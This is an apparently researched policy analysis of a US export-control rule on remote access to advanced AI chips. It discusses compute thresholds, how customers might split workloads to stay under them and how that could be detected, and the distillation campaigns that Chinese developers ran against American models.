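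The same document contains a separate control on shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. This control applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are, so an operator in Malaysia may need a licence for its chips even if it has never had a Chinese customer. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt, provided they file reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

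### Whose headquarters count, and what counts as access

The rule covers customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, the US arms-embargo list. That list has more than twenty countries, including Iran and North Korea, but the rule is mainly about China. BIS took the test from its 2023 control on chip sales, and calls the new control "a logical extension" of its existing controls.

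The test works well for a subsidiary, because the provider only has to follow the chain of ownership to the top. It works less well for a company that started in China and later moved its headquarters and holding company to Singapore, or for a joint venture with a 40% Chinese shareholder. Neither seems to meet the test on those facts alone. But BIS also requires data centres and chip exporters to check for "direct or indirect ownership or control" by anyone in the listed countries, which is broader. A provider may have to find out about the 40% shareholder and then conclude that it needs no licence.

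The access can be "direct or indirect" and "to or for" a covered company. "Indirect" presumably covers resellers. If the Norwegian operator rents its chips to a broker in Dubai, who rents them to a Chinese developer, the developer still has indirect access. "For" seems meant to cover contractors. A European company that trains a model for a Chinese client is using the computing power for that client, even if the client never logs in.

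### The knowledge standard

These rules depend on somebody knowing where the computing power is going. BIS's regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and BIS can infer this awareness when a person deliberately avoids the facts. A sales manager has knowledge in this sense if they notice that a new data centre's only tenant has a parent company in Beijing and decide not to ask more questions.

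Under BIS's general guidance, an exporter can normally rely on what a customer tells it, unless there are warning signs or a specific rule requires more. The new rule does require more of data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters, which must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. BIS's summary does not list the steps this involves, and the word "robust" gives companies little indication of when they have done enough.

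The seller's liability depends on what it knew at the time of the transaction. If it made proper inquiries and the operator lied, the seller has a defence and the operator may be liable. Liability is harder to assign when the chain is long. For example, an operator in Norway may know only a broker in Dubai, while the broker knows about the Chinese developer but has no chips to transfer. BIS's explanation mentions the owner, the operator or any "other party making the transfer", which might include the broker, but enforcing this in Dubai would be hard. Operators will probably have to require resellers by contract to disclose their customers.

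The 2024 cloud proposal and BIS's 2025 warning about weapons and military intelligence also used knowledge as the trigger. Without such a condition, a chip company would be liable for whatever its customers' customers did years later. But this condition favours whoever is good at hiding. Fist pointed out in 2024 that a foreign customer who can afford a frontier training run can also afford shell companies and fake identification.

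### Services already running, and the dates

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, the day it appeared in the Federal Register. A data centre that was already providing covered customers with more than 12,000,000 TPP has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also includes a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments that were already on their way.

An operator that misses the February deadline and carries on will "face future export restrictions". This is an odd penalty, since one would expect the operator simply to be in breach. The reason may be that BIS has a weak legal case. The operator received its chips lawfully, renting them out was not an export, and continuing to serve the same customer is not a new transfer. BIS can still deny the operator more chips, which is a serious threat to a growing data centre. Morrison Foerster call the rule's assertions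 about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

This is an interim final rule, so companies must comply with it even while they contest it. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, which leaves BIS four weeks to make any changes before the February deadline.

### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems because it does not consider them the same kind of threat. Without the exemption, the rule would also have covered Chinese shopping and video apps that rent large numbers of chips abroad just to serve their foreign users.

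According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the exemption applies only if the customer uses the capacity exclusively for recommendations, and it comes with reporting requirements. A customer that runs recommendations during the day and trains a language model on the same chips at night would lose the exemption, but only if someone noticed. Because providers can usually only guess what customers run on their chips, this clause depends on the customer's word more than any other in the rule.

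### What the 12,000,000 applies to

BIS's explanation of the rule does not make clear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all covered customers combined. BIS describes the control in one place as covering access for "an entity" headquartered in the listed countries, and in another as covering data centres that supply "companies" headquartered there. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) paraphrases the threshold in the singular, as capacity provided "to or for a company", while Morrison Foerster use the plural.

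Suppose a data centre has twenty unrelated Chinese customers, each renting 50 H100s. Each customer has about 0.8 million TPP, well below the line, but together they have 15.8 million. If the line applies to each customer separately, the operator needs no licence, but if it applies to their combined total, the operator needed one before it took on the sixteenth customer. In that case, the sixteenth customer's legal position depended on fifteen other contracts it had never seen.

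The singular wording favours the per-customer reading. So does the aim of preventing frontier training, since twenty unrelated small companies can't train a frontier model just by renting from the same operator. But a combined total is much harder to evade with shell companies. Morrison Foerster treat the threshold and how to calculate the total as key issues for comment. They also suggest that operators consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which hints at an even stricter possibility, that a shared pool might count in full if covered customers can draw on it. Until BIS clarifies, a cautious operator would add together the totals for all its covered customers and apply for a licence if the sum passes 12,000,000.

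It is also unclear how to count a customer that reserves more than it uses. If the games company reserves 1,000 H100s but never runs more than 600 at once, it has 15.8 million TPP reserved and at most 9.5 million in use. The word "access" suggests that the reservation counts, because the customer could use all 1,000 at any time. The use of TPP also suggests this, because TPP measures how fast chips can run, not how much work they have done. But BIS also refers to data centres that "supply significant volumes of compute", which sounds more like a quantity delivered.

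Access is even harder to define for pay-as-you-go customers, because they reserve nothing. It might mean the most chips they have ever run at once, or the most their account would let them run. A provider can avoid this ambiguity by capping each covered account, and the total for all of them, below the threshold. This takes little effort and gives auditors a number they can check.

### Does calling a model count as access to computing power?

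A customer that sends prompts to somebody else's model uses chips but does not choose what they run. Before November 2026, such a customer was fairly safe legally. Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter that carried Fist's analysis, observed in January 2024 that no US policy stopped OpenAI or Google from selling access to their models in China. An API call also fits BIS's old position on hosted software, because the user receives answers, not the model. An API key does not look like the "software license key" that would have changed the result, since a licence key typically unlocks a copy of the software for the customer to run, while an API key lets the customer send requests to the provider's copy.

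The new rule arguably reaches some API use. Its wording covers "indirect" access and computing power provided "for" a company, and BIS has said it is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them. For a company that wants a thousand software agents for cyber-espionage, renting the model may work as well as renting the chips.

However, BIS writes about access to chips and computing power, not access to models or their outputs. TPP is also hard to apply to API customers, because a model provider mixes many customers' requests on the same chips and bills by the token, so it has no ready TPP figure for any one customer. Even if API calls do count, few customers would exceed the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. With a large model, that much computing power produces very roughly 7 billion tokens a day, which a big reseller might need but an ordinary business would not.

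Whether the rule applies may depend on the kind of API. Some providers let a customer reserve a fixed amount of capacity, which is much like renting chips with a model already installed. A managed training service such as Tinker is even more like renting chips, because the customer decides what to train and the provider's GPUs do the work. BIS wrote the rule partly to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, so providers of either service would be wise to assume that it applies to them. It probably does not apply to ordinary requests billed by the token, but only BIS or a court can settle the point.

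### Lines that bind developers

Several other governments have set compute thresholds that people often mention alongside the BIS rule but that serve a different purpose. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not.

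California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same compute threshold and, under her agreement with legislators, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

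| | What counts towards the line | Who must act | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS rule: 12,000,000 TPP | Capacity open to covered customers | Whoever exports or transfers the chips | A licence application |
| EU: 10^25 FLOP | Training of one model | The developer | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports |
| California: 10^26 FLOP | Training of one model, including later stages | The developer | Incident reports and, for large developers, a published safety framework |
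| New York: 10^26 FLOP | Training of one model, including later stages | The developer | Much the same as California |

A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s in Norway to run a chatbot crosses the BIS threshold but none of the other three. An American company that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP on its own chips in Texas isn't covered by the BIS rule, but it may have duties under all three developer laws, depending on where it sells the model and how much it earns. Those laws don't require cloud providers to identify their customers, and heavy use of a model through an API doesn't by itself bring someone under them.

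California's legislature also passed a bill that would have regulated cloud providers, SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer renting enough capacity to train a model above the bill's threshold, and to keep the ability to shut that customer down. The 2025 law dropped these requirements.

The tenfold difference between the EU's threshold and the two states' matters more now than when legislators chose them, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below the states' threshold, but the EU's still covers any of them above 10^25.

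### What Congress has done

Unlike BIS's rule, the Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to what the Commerce Department can control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. The House passed one version in September 2024, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. The House passed another in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate.

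The bill would still be useful to BIS now that the rule exists, because it would let BIS regulate access itself without having to find a shipment or a transfer to license. BIS could then regulate the long-running services whose legal status Morrison Foerster consider contestable, and potentially foreign customers' use of data centres in the United States.

Lawmakers have also tried to add chip controls to the defence bill, because Congress passes one every year. In 2025 the Senate's version included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips, but the final bill left it out. In early December 2026 Congress was again considering stricter chip controls for the defence bill, according to The Washington Sun.

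### The case for the rule and the case against

BIS defends the rule partly as consistent with its existing limits on who can receive the chips. It also argues that large amounts of computing could help foreign militaries and intelligence services develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. Within its limits, the consistency argument is hard to dispute. Schneider had been calling Chinese access to Western cloud providers an enormous loophole since October 2022, when the first big chip controls came out, and BIS took just over four years to act on it.

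Some objections question whether restricting access is wise. Fist argued in 2024 that if customers can easily switch to a foreign cloud, the United States may do better to keep them, monitor them and retain the option of cutting them off. This was a strong argument against rules that covered only American cloud companies, but it is weaker against the new rule, which applies to any foreign data centre containing the controlled chips. Customers who leave Amazon or Microsoft would still have to give up Nvidia's best chips to avoid the rule.

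Schneider raised a different doubt, about whether limiting training matters much when Chinese companies can download good open models from the West. But they still need chips to run those models at scale, and a limit on capacity applies to running them too. He also asked whether it might suit the United States for Chinese companies to depend on American models. If ordinary API calls are outside the rule, BIS has ended up close to that position, because the rule makes it harder to train a rival to an American model but lets American companies decide whether to sell access to their own models.

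Other objections concern how the rule was made. BIS issued it without prior notice or comment, and announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it. Stan reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The rule's authorship also matters to anyone trying to comply, because the officials it names for technical questions, such as how to count a customer's TPP, work at BIS.

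China's Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures. Singapore's response was milder but may matter more to how well the rule works, since many of the data centres and the companies behind them are in Southeast Asia. Its ministries said they were consulting affected companies and "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to get round other countries' export controls, according to EconoTimes. This is not a promise to enforce the American rule. BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export-control system.

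## Adding up access across accounts, sites and providers

A Chinese company can rent up to 758 H100s at a data centre in Norway without anyone needing a licence. If it wants more, it can open another account, sign up through a sister company, rent at a second site or try a different provider. Whether that puts it over the 12,000,000 TPP threshold depends on which rentals the rule adds together, and someone has to hold the records needed to add them up.

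### What to add together

The simplest total covers one account, and the provider's billing system already shows how many chips that account is using. But many honest companies have several accounts to keep teams or projects apart. Anyone can also open a second account in minutes, so a per-account threshold mostly catches customers who aren't trying to avoid it.

Adding up the accounts of a whole corporate group works better, if the provider can find out which customers have the same parent. Suppose a Beijing company has subsidiaries in Dublin and Singapore, each renting 500 H100s in the same building. Each subsidiary has 7.9 million TPP, and the group has 15.8 million. BIS's explanation does not settle whether sister companies share a threshold. Read literally, the singular "an entity", which Wiley also uses in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*,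 would mean counting the two subsidiaries separately.

To calculate a total per data centre, the operator also has to record where each chip is. Its total may still be incomplete, because several companies may share a building. In guidance on the old AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security recognised that one party may own the data centre while others own the chips or use the computing power. If three chip-rental companies lease space in one building and each rents 400 H100s to the same customer, the customer has 19 million TPP there. Each rental company sees only its own 6.3 million, and the landlord may see only how much electricity is used.

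Adding up access across all of a provider's sites avoids arguments about where one data centre ends and another begins. A large cloud company can calculate this total from its own customer records. This is probably the easiest improvement on a per-site limit, since the company has to identify which customers are covered anyway.

When a customer rents from unrelated providers, only the customer is sure to know the total. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was still mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rent Nvidia chips abroad in August 2026. The AI Diffusion Rule would have made counting easier, because BIS could have kept the count itself. Under BIS guidance, chips approved under a licence would have counted against the host country's allocation until the importing company qualified for its own. Rented capacity does not pass through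 a licensing office in the same way.

| Scope of the total | Records needed | Who holds them | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | Chips in use, with dates and times | The provider | The customer's other accounts |
| One corporate group at one provider | The same, plus who owns each customer | The provider, if it has traced the ownership | Companies that hide their parent |
| One data centre | Chips in use by location | Each company renting out chips there | The customer's other sites |
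| One provider, all sites | Chips in use at every site | The provider's head office | Other providers |
| All providers | Matching customer identities and dated records from each | Nobody except the customer | Providers outside the scheme |

### Over what period

TPP measures speed, so a TPP total describes a single moment. A customer that rents 500 H100s in March and a different 500 in April never has more than 7.9 million TPP. The operator needs time-stamped records to show this, because a customer that used 1,000 chips for half the month could receive the same monthly bill as one that used 500 for all of it.

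FLOP accumulate, so a FLOP threshold needs a start date and an end date. The AI Diffusion Rule's allowance was 26.9 million TPP per calendar year for each "ultimate consignee", or final recipient, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). A buyer could therefore have used one full allowance in December and another in January, getting about 3,400 H100s within a few weeks. A calendar-year limit on rented computation would have the same weakness. A customer could split a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP evenly between July to December and January to June, and neither year's total would reach 10^26.

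A rolling period avoids this. Eighteen months is a sensible length if Seferis and Fist are right that no developer would spend much longer on one model. The provider would have to keep dated records of each customer's chips for at least that long, but would not need to keep the customer's code or data.

### Testing "linked data centers"

BIS counts TPP at a single data centre or across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster summarise these as networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". Digital links are enough, so the facilities need not be close together.

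The clearest case is one operator that runs two sites as a single machine. WhiteFibre, which rents out GPUs, began selling such a system in October 2026. It joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart and presents them to customers as one cluster, according to *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026). If an operator abroad did the same and rented 500 H100s at each site to one Chinese customer, it would have to count all 1,000.

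Many operators would find the definition harder to apply. A typical cloud company's sites share a login system and keep backups of one another's data, and its software may send a new job to whichever site has free chips, but no single job runs across two sites. These sites share resources, replicate data and arguably balance workloads, but it is unclear whether they do so as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to assess whether their capacity counts together, and lawyers can't be much more specific until BIS gives examples.

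Suppose one customer rents 700 H100s from a company in Norway and 700 from an unrelated company in Iceland. The customer has 11.1 million TPP at each site and 22.2 million in all. The two sites share nothing except a customer, so they are not linked, and neither operator needs a licence. This would apparently be true even if the customer told both operators about both rentals, because the definition concerns the facilities. But if a broker pooled the chips at both sites and moved jobs between them, the sites might become linked, even if their owners had no contact with each other.

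The hardest case is a training run that the same customer spreads over sites in Norway and Iceland using its own software. During the run, the sites hold copies of the same model, divide the work and exchange updates over the internet. This fits the definition well if a customer's software can do the linking, but "facilities networked" more naturally describes something the operators have built. On the broader reading, two facilities could be linked and then separated within a week without either operator doing anything.

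Even on the broader reading, the rule would be hard to enforce here. The duty to get a licence depends on what an operator knows, and each operator sees only a customer with 700 chips and some outgoing traffic. If one company owned both sites, it could compare their records and would have much less excuse for not knowing.

### Eleven site-years

A customer could therefore stay just below the threshold at several unlinked sites and still do a great deal of computing. At 12,000,000 TPP, a site performs about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP a year, assuming 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. Then:

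10^26 ÷ (9.5 × 10^24) ≈ 10.6 site-years

A run of 10^26 FLOP using 16-bit numbers takes eleven sites one year, rounded up. Using 8-bit numbers cuts this to 5.3 site-years. If the sites are idle for a fifth of the time while waiting for one another, the 16-bit figure rises to 13.2 site-years.

| Time allowed for 10^26 FLOP | Sites needed at 16 bits | Sites needed at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 7 or 8 | 4 |
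| 1 year | 11 | 6 |
| 100 days | 39 | 20 |

At $2.50 per H100 per hour, the customer would pay each site about $17 million a year. That would make it a valuable customer for a small provider, but not an implausibly large one. The eleven sites together would charge about $175 million, the same as a single site would charge for all the work, so splitting the work adds no cost apart from lost efficiency.

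Finding 39 suitable sites for a 100-day run would be much harder than finding eleven, and the customer would have to manage 39 contracts. At the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which Anthropic now recommends, two sites would be enough to finish in a little over six months. The calculation also assumes that the sites can work on one model together, which has long been difficult.

### How well training works over slow links

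In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips hold copies of the same model and process different batches of data. After each batch, the groups combine their results and update every copy. Seferis and Fist explain that each update requires every group to exchange an amount of data comparable to the size of the whole model. This is why developers have put their chips in one place and joined them with very fast connections.

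A model with a trillion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 2 terabytes. Seferis and Fist use the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each token of training data. On that estimate, eleven sites at the BIS threshold would finish a batch of 10 million tokens about every 18 seconds. To exchange 2 terabytes in that time, each site would need a connection of almost 900 gigabits a second.

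Developers can cut this by letting each site train alone for many batches before combining its results with the others'. Seferis and Fist describe experiments from 2023 and 2024 that reduced communication about 500-fold and produced models about as good as those from standard training. For the trillion-parameter model, each site would then exchange 2 terabytes every two and a half hours, which takes less than 2 gigabits a second and can be carried by an ordinary commercial fibre connection.

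The models in those experiments had between 100 million and 1 billion parameters, and Seferis and Fist put the hardware at four servers with eight chips each. Later that year, Prime Intellect, the start-up behind the 2024 experiment, trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. By the same six-operations estimate, that took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, still roughly 1,700 times less than 10^26.

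Training across sites works at much larger scales when the owner can pay for fast private connections. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, using its own network. According to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026), limits on power and cooling were pushing clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips beyond single data centres by November 2026, and Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to join sites in different regions. This means that more and more legitimate training runs will involve several sites, so a regulator can't treat multi-site training as suspicious in itself. These examples don't show, however, that a customer could train a frontier model over ordinary connections between unrelated providers.

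On this evidence, an eleven-site run of 10^26 FLOP looks possible in principle but would be a serious engineering risk. A customer with $175 million to spend might well look instead for one large provider that asks its customers few questions.

### Detecting compute structuring

Compute structuring means dividing or disguising a workload so that it stays below a regulatory threshold. The name comes from banking, where structuring means breaking a large transaction into small ones to avoid a report. Seferis and Fist describe three forms:

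- running a training job in stages, with each stage picking up the partly trained weights from the last, perhaps at another provider
- running parts of the job at the same time in different places and exchanging updates
- making training look like something else, such as inference or a weather simulation

They consider training in stages the easiest option, because the training itself hardly changes. It would defeat a limit on FLOP per job but does much less against a limit on capacity, which slows a run however the customer divides it.

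Their detection method first sorts jobs by the total operations each could perform, its speed, and the bandwidth between its machines. It classifies a job as training if all three are high, as potential training if one or two are high, and ignores it otherwise. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest a single-job limit of 10^24, so that the method still detects pieces a hundredth of the full size. Running at peak speed, 758 H100s would pass 10^24 operations in a little over two weeks.

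The method then adds up all of a customer's remaining jobs that ran one after another, across all providers. It adds up jobs that ran at the same time only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total number of operations or the combined speed is too high, somebody inspects the customer.

Seferis and Fist propose setting the speed limit low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. Spreading 10^26 operations over four years means 7.9 × 10^17 a second, or about 12.7 million TPP at 16 bits and full utilisation. That is very close to BIS's figure, though BIS may not have arrived at it this way. BIS's limit is much weaker, however, because it applies to one site or one set of linked sites, while Seferis and Fist's applies to everything a customer rents.

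Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, but they base this on assumptions about what providers can record and share. They did not run the method on real logs, so it has no measured error rate. The method looks likely to produce many false alarms for jobs run in sequence, because it doesn't check whether one job uses the results of another. A drug company that trained thirty unrelated models in a row would look the same as a developer training one model in thirty stages. Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections, arguing that only a few companies can afford frontier training. That was reasonable for runs of 10^26 FLOP, but at 10^25, or about $17.5 million of rented chips, there would be far more companies to inspect.

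The test for jobs running at the same time depends heavily on how much data it lets them exchange. Seferis and Fist suggest setting the limit by multiplying the size of the model by the expected number of updates, then reducing the result by a "few orders of magnitude" for safety. If developers exchange 500 times less data than usual, a limit reduced 100-fold would miss them, and one reduced 1,000-fold would catch them by only a factor of two. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method would fail if sites could train almost independently. They argue that even a 1,000-fold reduction in traffic would leave a lot of it at the frontier, arriving at regular intervals, and that training jobs normally exchange nothing with the outside world. The last point is getting weaker as honest developers spread their runs over several sites.

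### Telling training from inference

A FLOP threshold for training makes sense only if the provider can tell which jobs are training. TPP mostly avoids this problem, although BIS's exemption for recommender systems brings some of it back.

Power and network data give a provider some clues about whether a customer is training a model or running one. Chips training a model work in step, so their power draw tends to rise and fall together, while a chatbot's load follows its users' waking hours. But running a model overnight on ten million documents produces a steady load with little internet traffic, much as training does, and reinforcement learning mixes the two patterns.

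Researchers reached 95% accuracy on a public dataset, but this result is less relevant than it looks because their classifiers distinguished between kinds of AI model, not between training and inference. Seferis and Fist also consider the public records of cloud workloads, including those from Google and MIT, unrepresentative of frontier training.

Even if the 95% accuracy carried over, most alarms would be false if reportable training runs were rare. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs a year and 20 of them are training runs it should report. A classifier that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job would find 19 of the 20, but it would also raise about 500 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 27 would be real. The provider could use the alarms to decide which customers to call, but they wouldn't be reliable enough to decide which ones to report.

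Adding up a customer's access is harder if the customer disguises a training job, though perhaps less so than one might expect. Seferis and Fist point out that a customer can add fake activity to the job but cannot remove the computation it needs, so a high total will still be visible. Their argument is less convincing for bandwidth, because a different training method can reduce the traffic between machines without faking anything.

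The chips might eventually provide better evidence. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposed that hardware could attest to facts about a job, such as whether it was a training run, without revealing the customer's code. Seferis and Fist cite its estimate that building this into AI chips and servers would take two to four years. Until providers have such hardware, asking the customer and checking the answer against billing records is probably more useful than a classifier alone.

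### A shared registry

None of these methods can find a customer that splits its work between unrelated providers unless someone combines the providers' records. Seferis and Fist propose that providers report large jobs to one another or to a central regulator, using customer identifiers instead of legal names. They think this would be technically easy, partly because they assume fewer than ten providers can run frontier training. They expect it to be harder to get the United States, the EU and China to agree on a common system.

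The assumption of fewer than ten providers does not hold at the BIS threshold. Far more companies can supply 758 H100s than can supply a frontier training run, and a customer splitting its work could use any of them. The registry would need to include small operators in many countries, some of which may have no legal duty to report and may not want to upset a customer worth $17 million.

Replacing names with identifiers also protects customers' privacy less than it seems to. A customer's identifier has to be the same at every provider so that the totals can be added up, but the pattern of rentals may then reveal who the customer is. If a customer suddenly books 30,000 chips for 100 days under one identifier, people in the industry could make a good guess at who is about to train a model and when it might come out.

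Sharing customer data is most awkward when providers do it directly, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models. Providers could also use information about customers and volumes to avoid competing with one another, and competition authorities dislike such exchanges. A small provider might reasonably fear that a larger one would use the registry to find the small provider's best customers.

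A better arrangement could be modeled on American banks, which report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury but not to rival banks. Splitting transactions to avoid a report is itself a crime, even if the money was earned legally. Compute providers could similarly report to a registry run by a government office, which would reply only when a customer's combined total had crossed the threshold. The office would need the customer's identity, the number and type of chips, and the dates, but not prices, code or data.

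The reporting threshold would have to be well below the licensing threshold. If providers reported covered customers with at least 1,200,000 TPP, or about 76 H100s, the registry would detect any total over 12,000,000 TPP that a customer had split evenly among up to ten providers. A lower reporting threshold would detect totals split among more providers, but would also mean collecting data on many more ordinary businesses. Foreign intelligence services would also very much want the office's list of who was using large amounts of AI computing and where.

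As a cheaper first step, each provider could ask covered customers for a signed statement of how much compute they rent elsewhere. Some would lie, but a false statement would give the government something to act on, and the signed statement would help an honest provider show that it had asked. If BIS added up access across each provider's own sites and required this declaration, it would close most of the easy gaps without a registry. The case for a registry would be much stronger if someone showed that large training runs work well over ordinary connections between unrelated providers.

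## Setting a threshold for access to a model through an API

A limit on computing capacity suits customers who rent chips, because the number of chips they can access determines what they can train. An API customer, by contrast, buys only answers from a model the developer has already trained, and these take very little computing to produce. Even if the BIS rule turns out to cover API calls, its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP would hardly ever affect someone trying to copy or misuse a model.

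The best-documented case is still the distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, which involved 16 million exchanges and 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The three Chinese developers Anthropic accused had somewhat different aims.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought | What pointed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grades for answers, politically safe replies | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
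| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer control, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

DeepSeek's requests were the most varied. Some gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it, which produces worked examples for training another model. Others had Claude score answers against a set of criteria, so that it could act as the judge in another model's reinforcement learning. A third group asked for harmless versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to change the subject.

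Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions but did not publish the logs behind them. The case against MiniMax looks strongest, because Anthropic was watching the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, which is good evidence of what those researchers did but weaker evidence of company policy. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI guessed in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that a small team was responsible and that most of DeepSeek's training staff knew nothing about it.

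### The computation behind 16 million exchanges

The rule of thumb of two operations per active parameter for each token gives an estimate of the computing involved. Anthropic did not give the length of the exchanges or the size of its models, so the figures of 2,000 tokens and 100 billion active parameters here are only illustrative:

16 × 10^6 exchanges × 2,000 tokens × 2 FLOP × 10^11 active parameters ≈ 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP

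That is less than 1/15,000 of 10^26 FLOP. At this rate, the three companies would have needed about 250 billion exchanges to reach 10^26 FLOP.

Both assumptions could easily be too low. An exchange in which Claude works through a programming task can be very long, and Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange when he estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4.x models have 450 billion active parameters. The last column below shows how long 758 H100s, the number at the BIS threshold, would take to do the work at 10% utilisation.

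| Tokens per exchange | Active parameters | Total FLOP | How many times less than 10^26 | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 billion | 6.4 × 10^21 | 15,600 | 1 day |
| 10,000 | 100 billion | 3.2 × 10^22 | 3,100 | 5 days |
| 2,000 | 450 billion | 2.9 × 10^22 | 3,500 | 4 days |
| 25,000 | 100 billion | 8.0 × 10^22 | 1,250 | 12 days |
| 25,000 | 450 billion | 3.6 × 10^23 | 280 | 8 weeks |

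Even at the highest estimate, the three companies' campaigns together would have kept only about 230 H100s busy if spread over six months. With any plausible figures, the campaigns fall far below a threshold designed for training runs.

The mismatch is just as large in a case with better-known numbers. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on examples written by its R1 model. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), this took about 800,000 examples of 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so generating those examples took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 13,000 times as much. Among the smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the largest has 32 billion parameters and scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The smallest has 1.5 billion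 parameters and scored 28.9%.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

How strict an API threshold should be depends partly on how much damage distillation does, and the US and Chinese governments disagree sharply about that. In a joint advisory on September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three that Anthropic had named. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, they called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They also said DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model was misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

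The agencies were more careful about the Chinese government's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that this is an inference, and a much weaker claim than saying the state directed them.

Some of the advisory's details don't support its larger claim. SecureWorld's summary lists Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those four came out. It could have used their outputs to train later updates, but not the original versions. For those, it might have used some of the older GPT-4 variants on the same list.

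The agencies also accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, about five weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* concludes from the timing that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, although it could help later models.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no basis in fact or law. In Sinocism's translation, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry calls distillation a neutral technique used worldwide and accuses Washington of double standards because American companies distil Chinese models too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how American developers build on Chinese work, but they use open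 models, which Chinese companies publish for others to download. So this comparison doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. The ministry also argues that American companies' geographic restrictions are unfair, which comes closer to a defence of getting round them.

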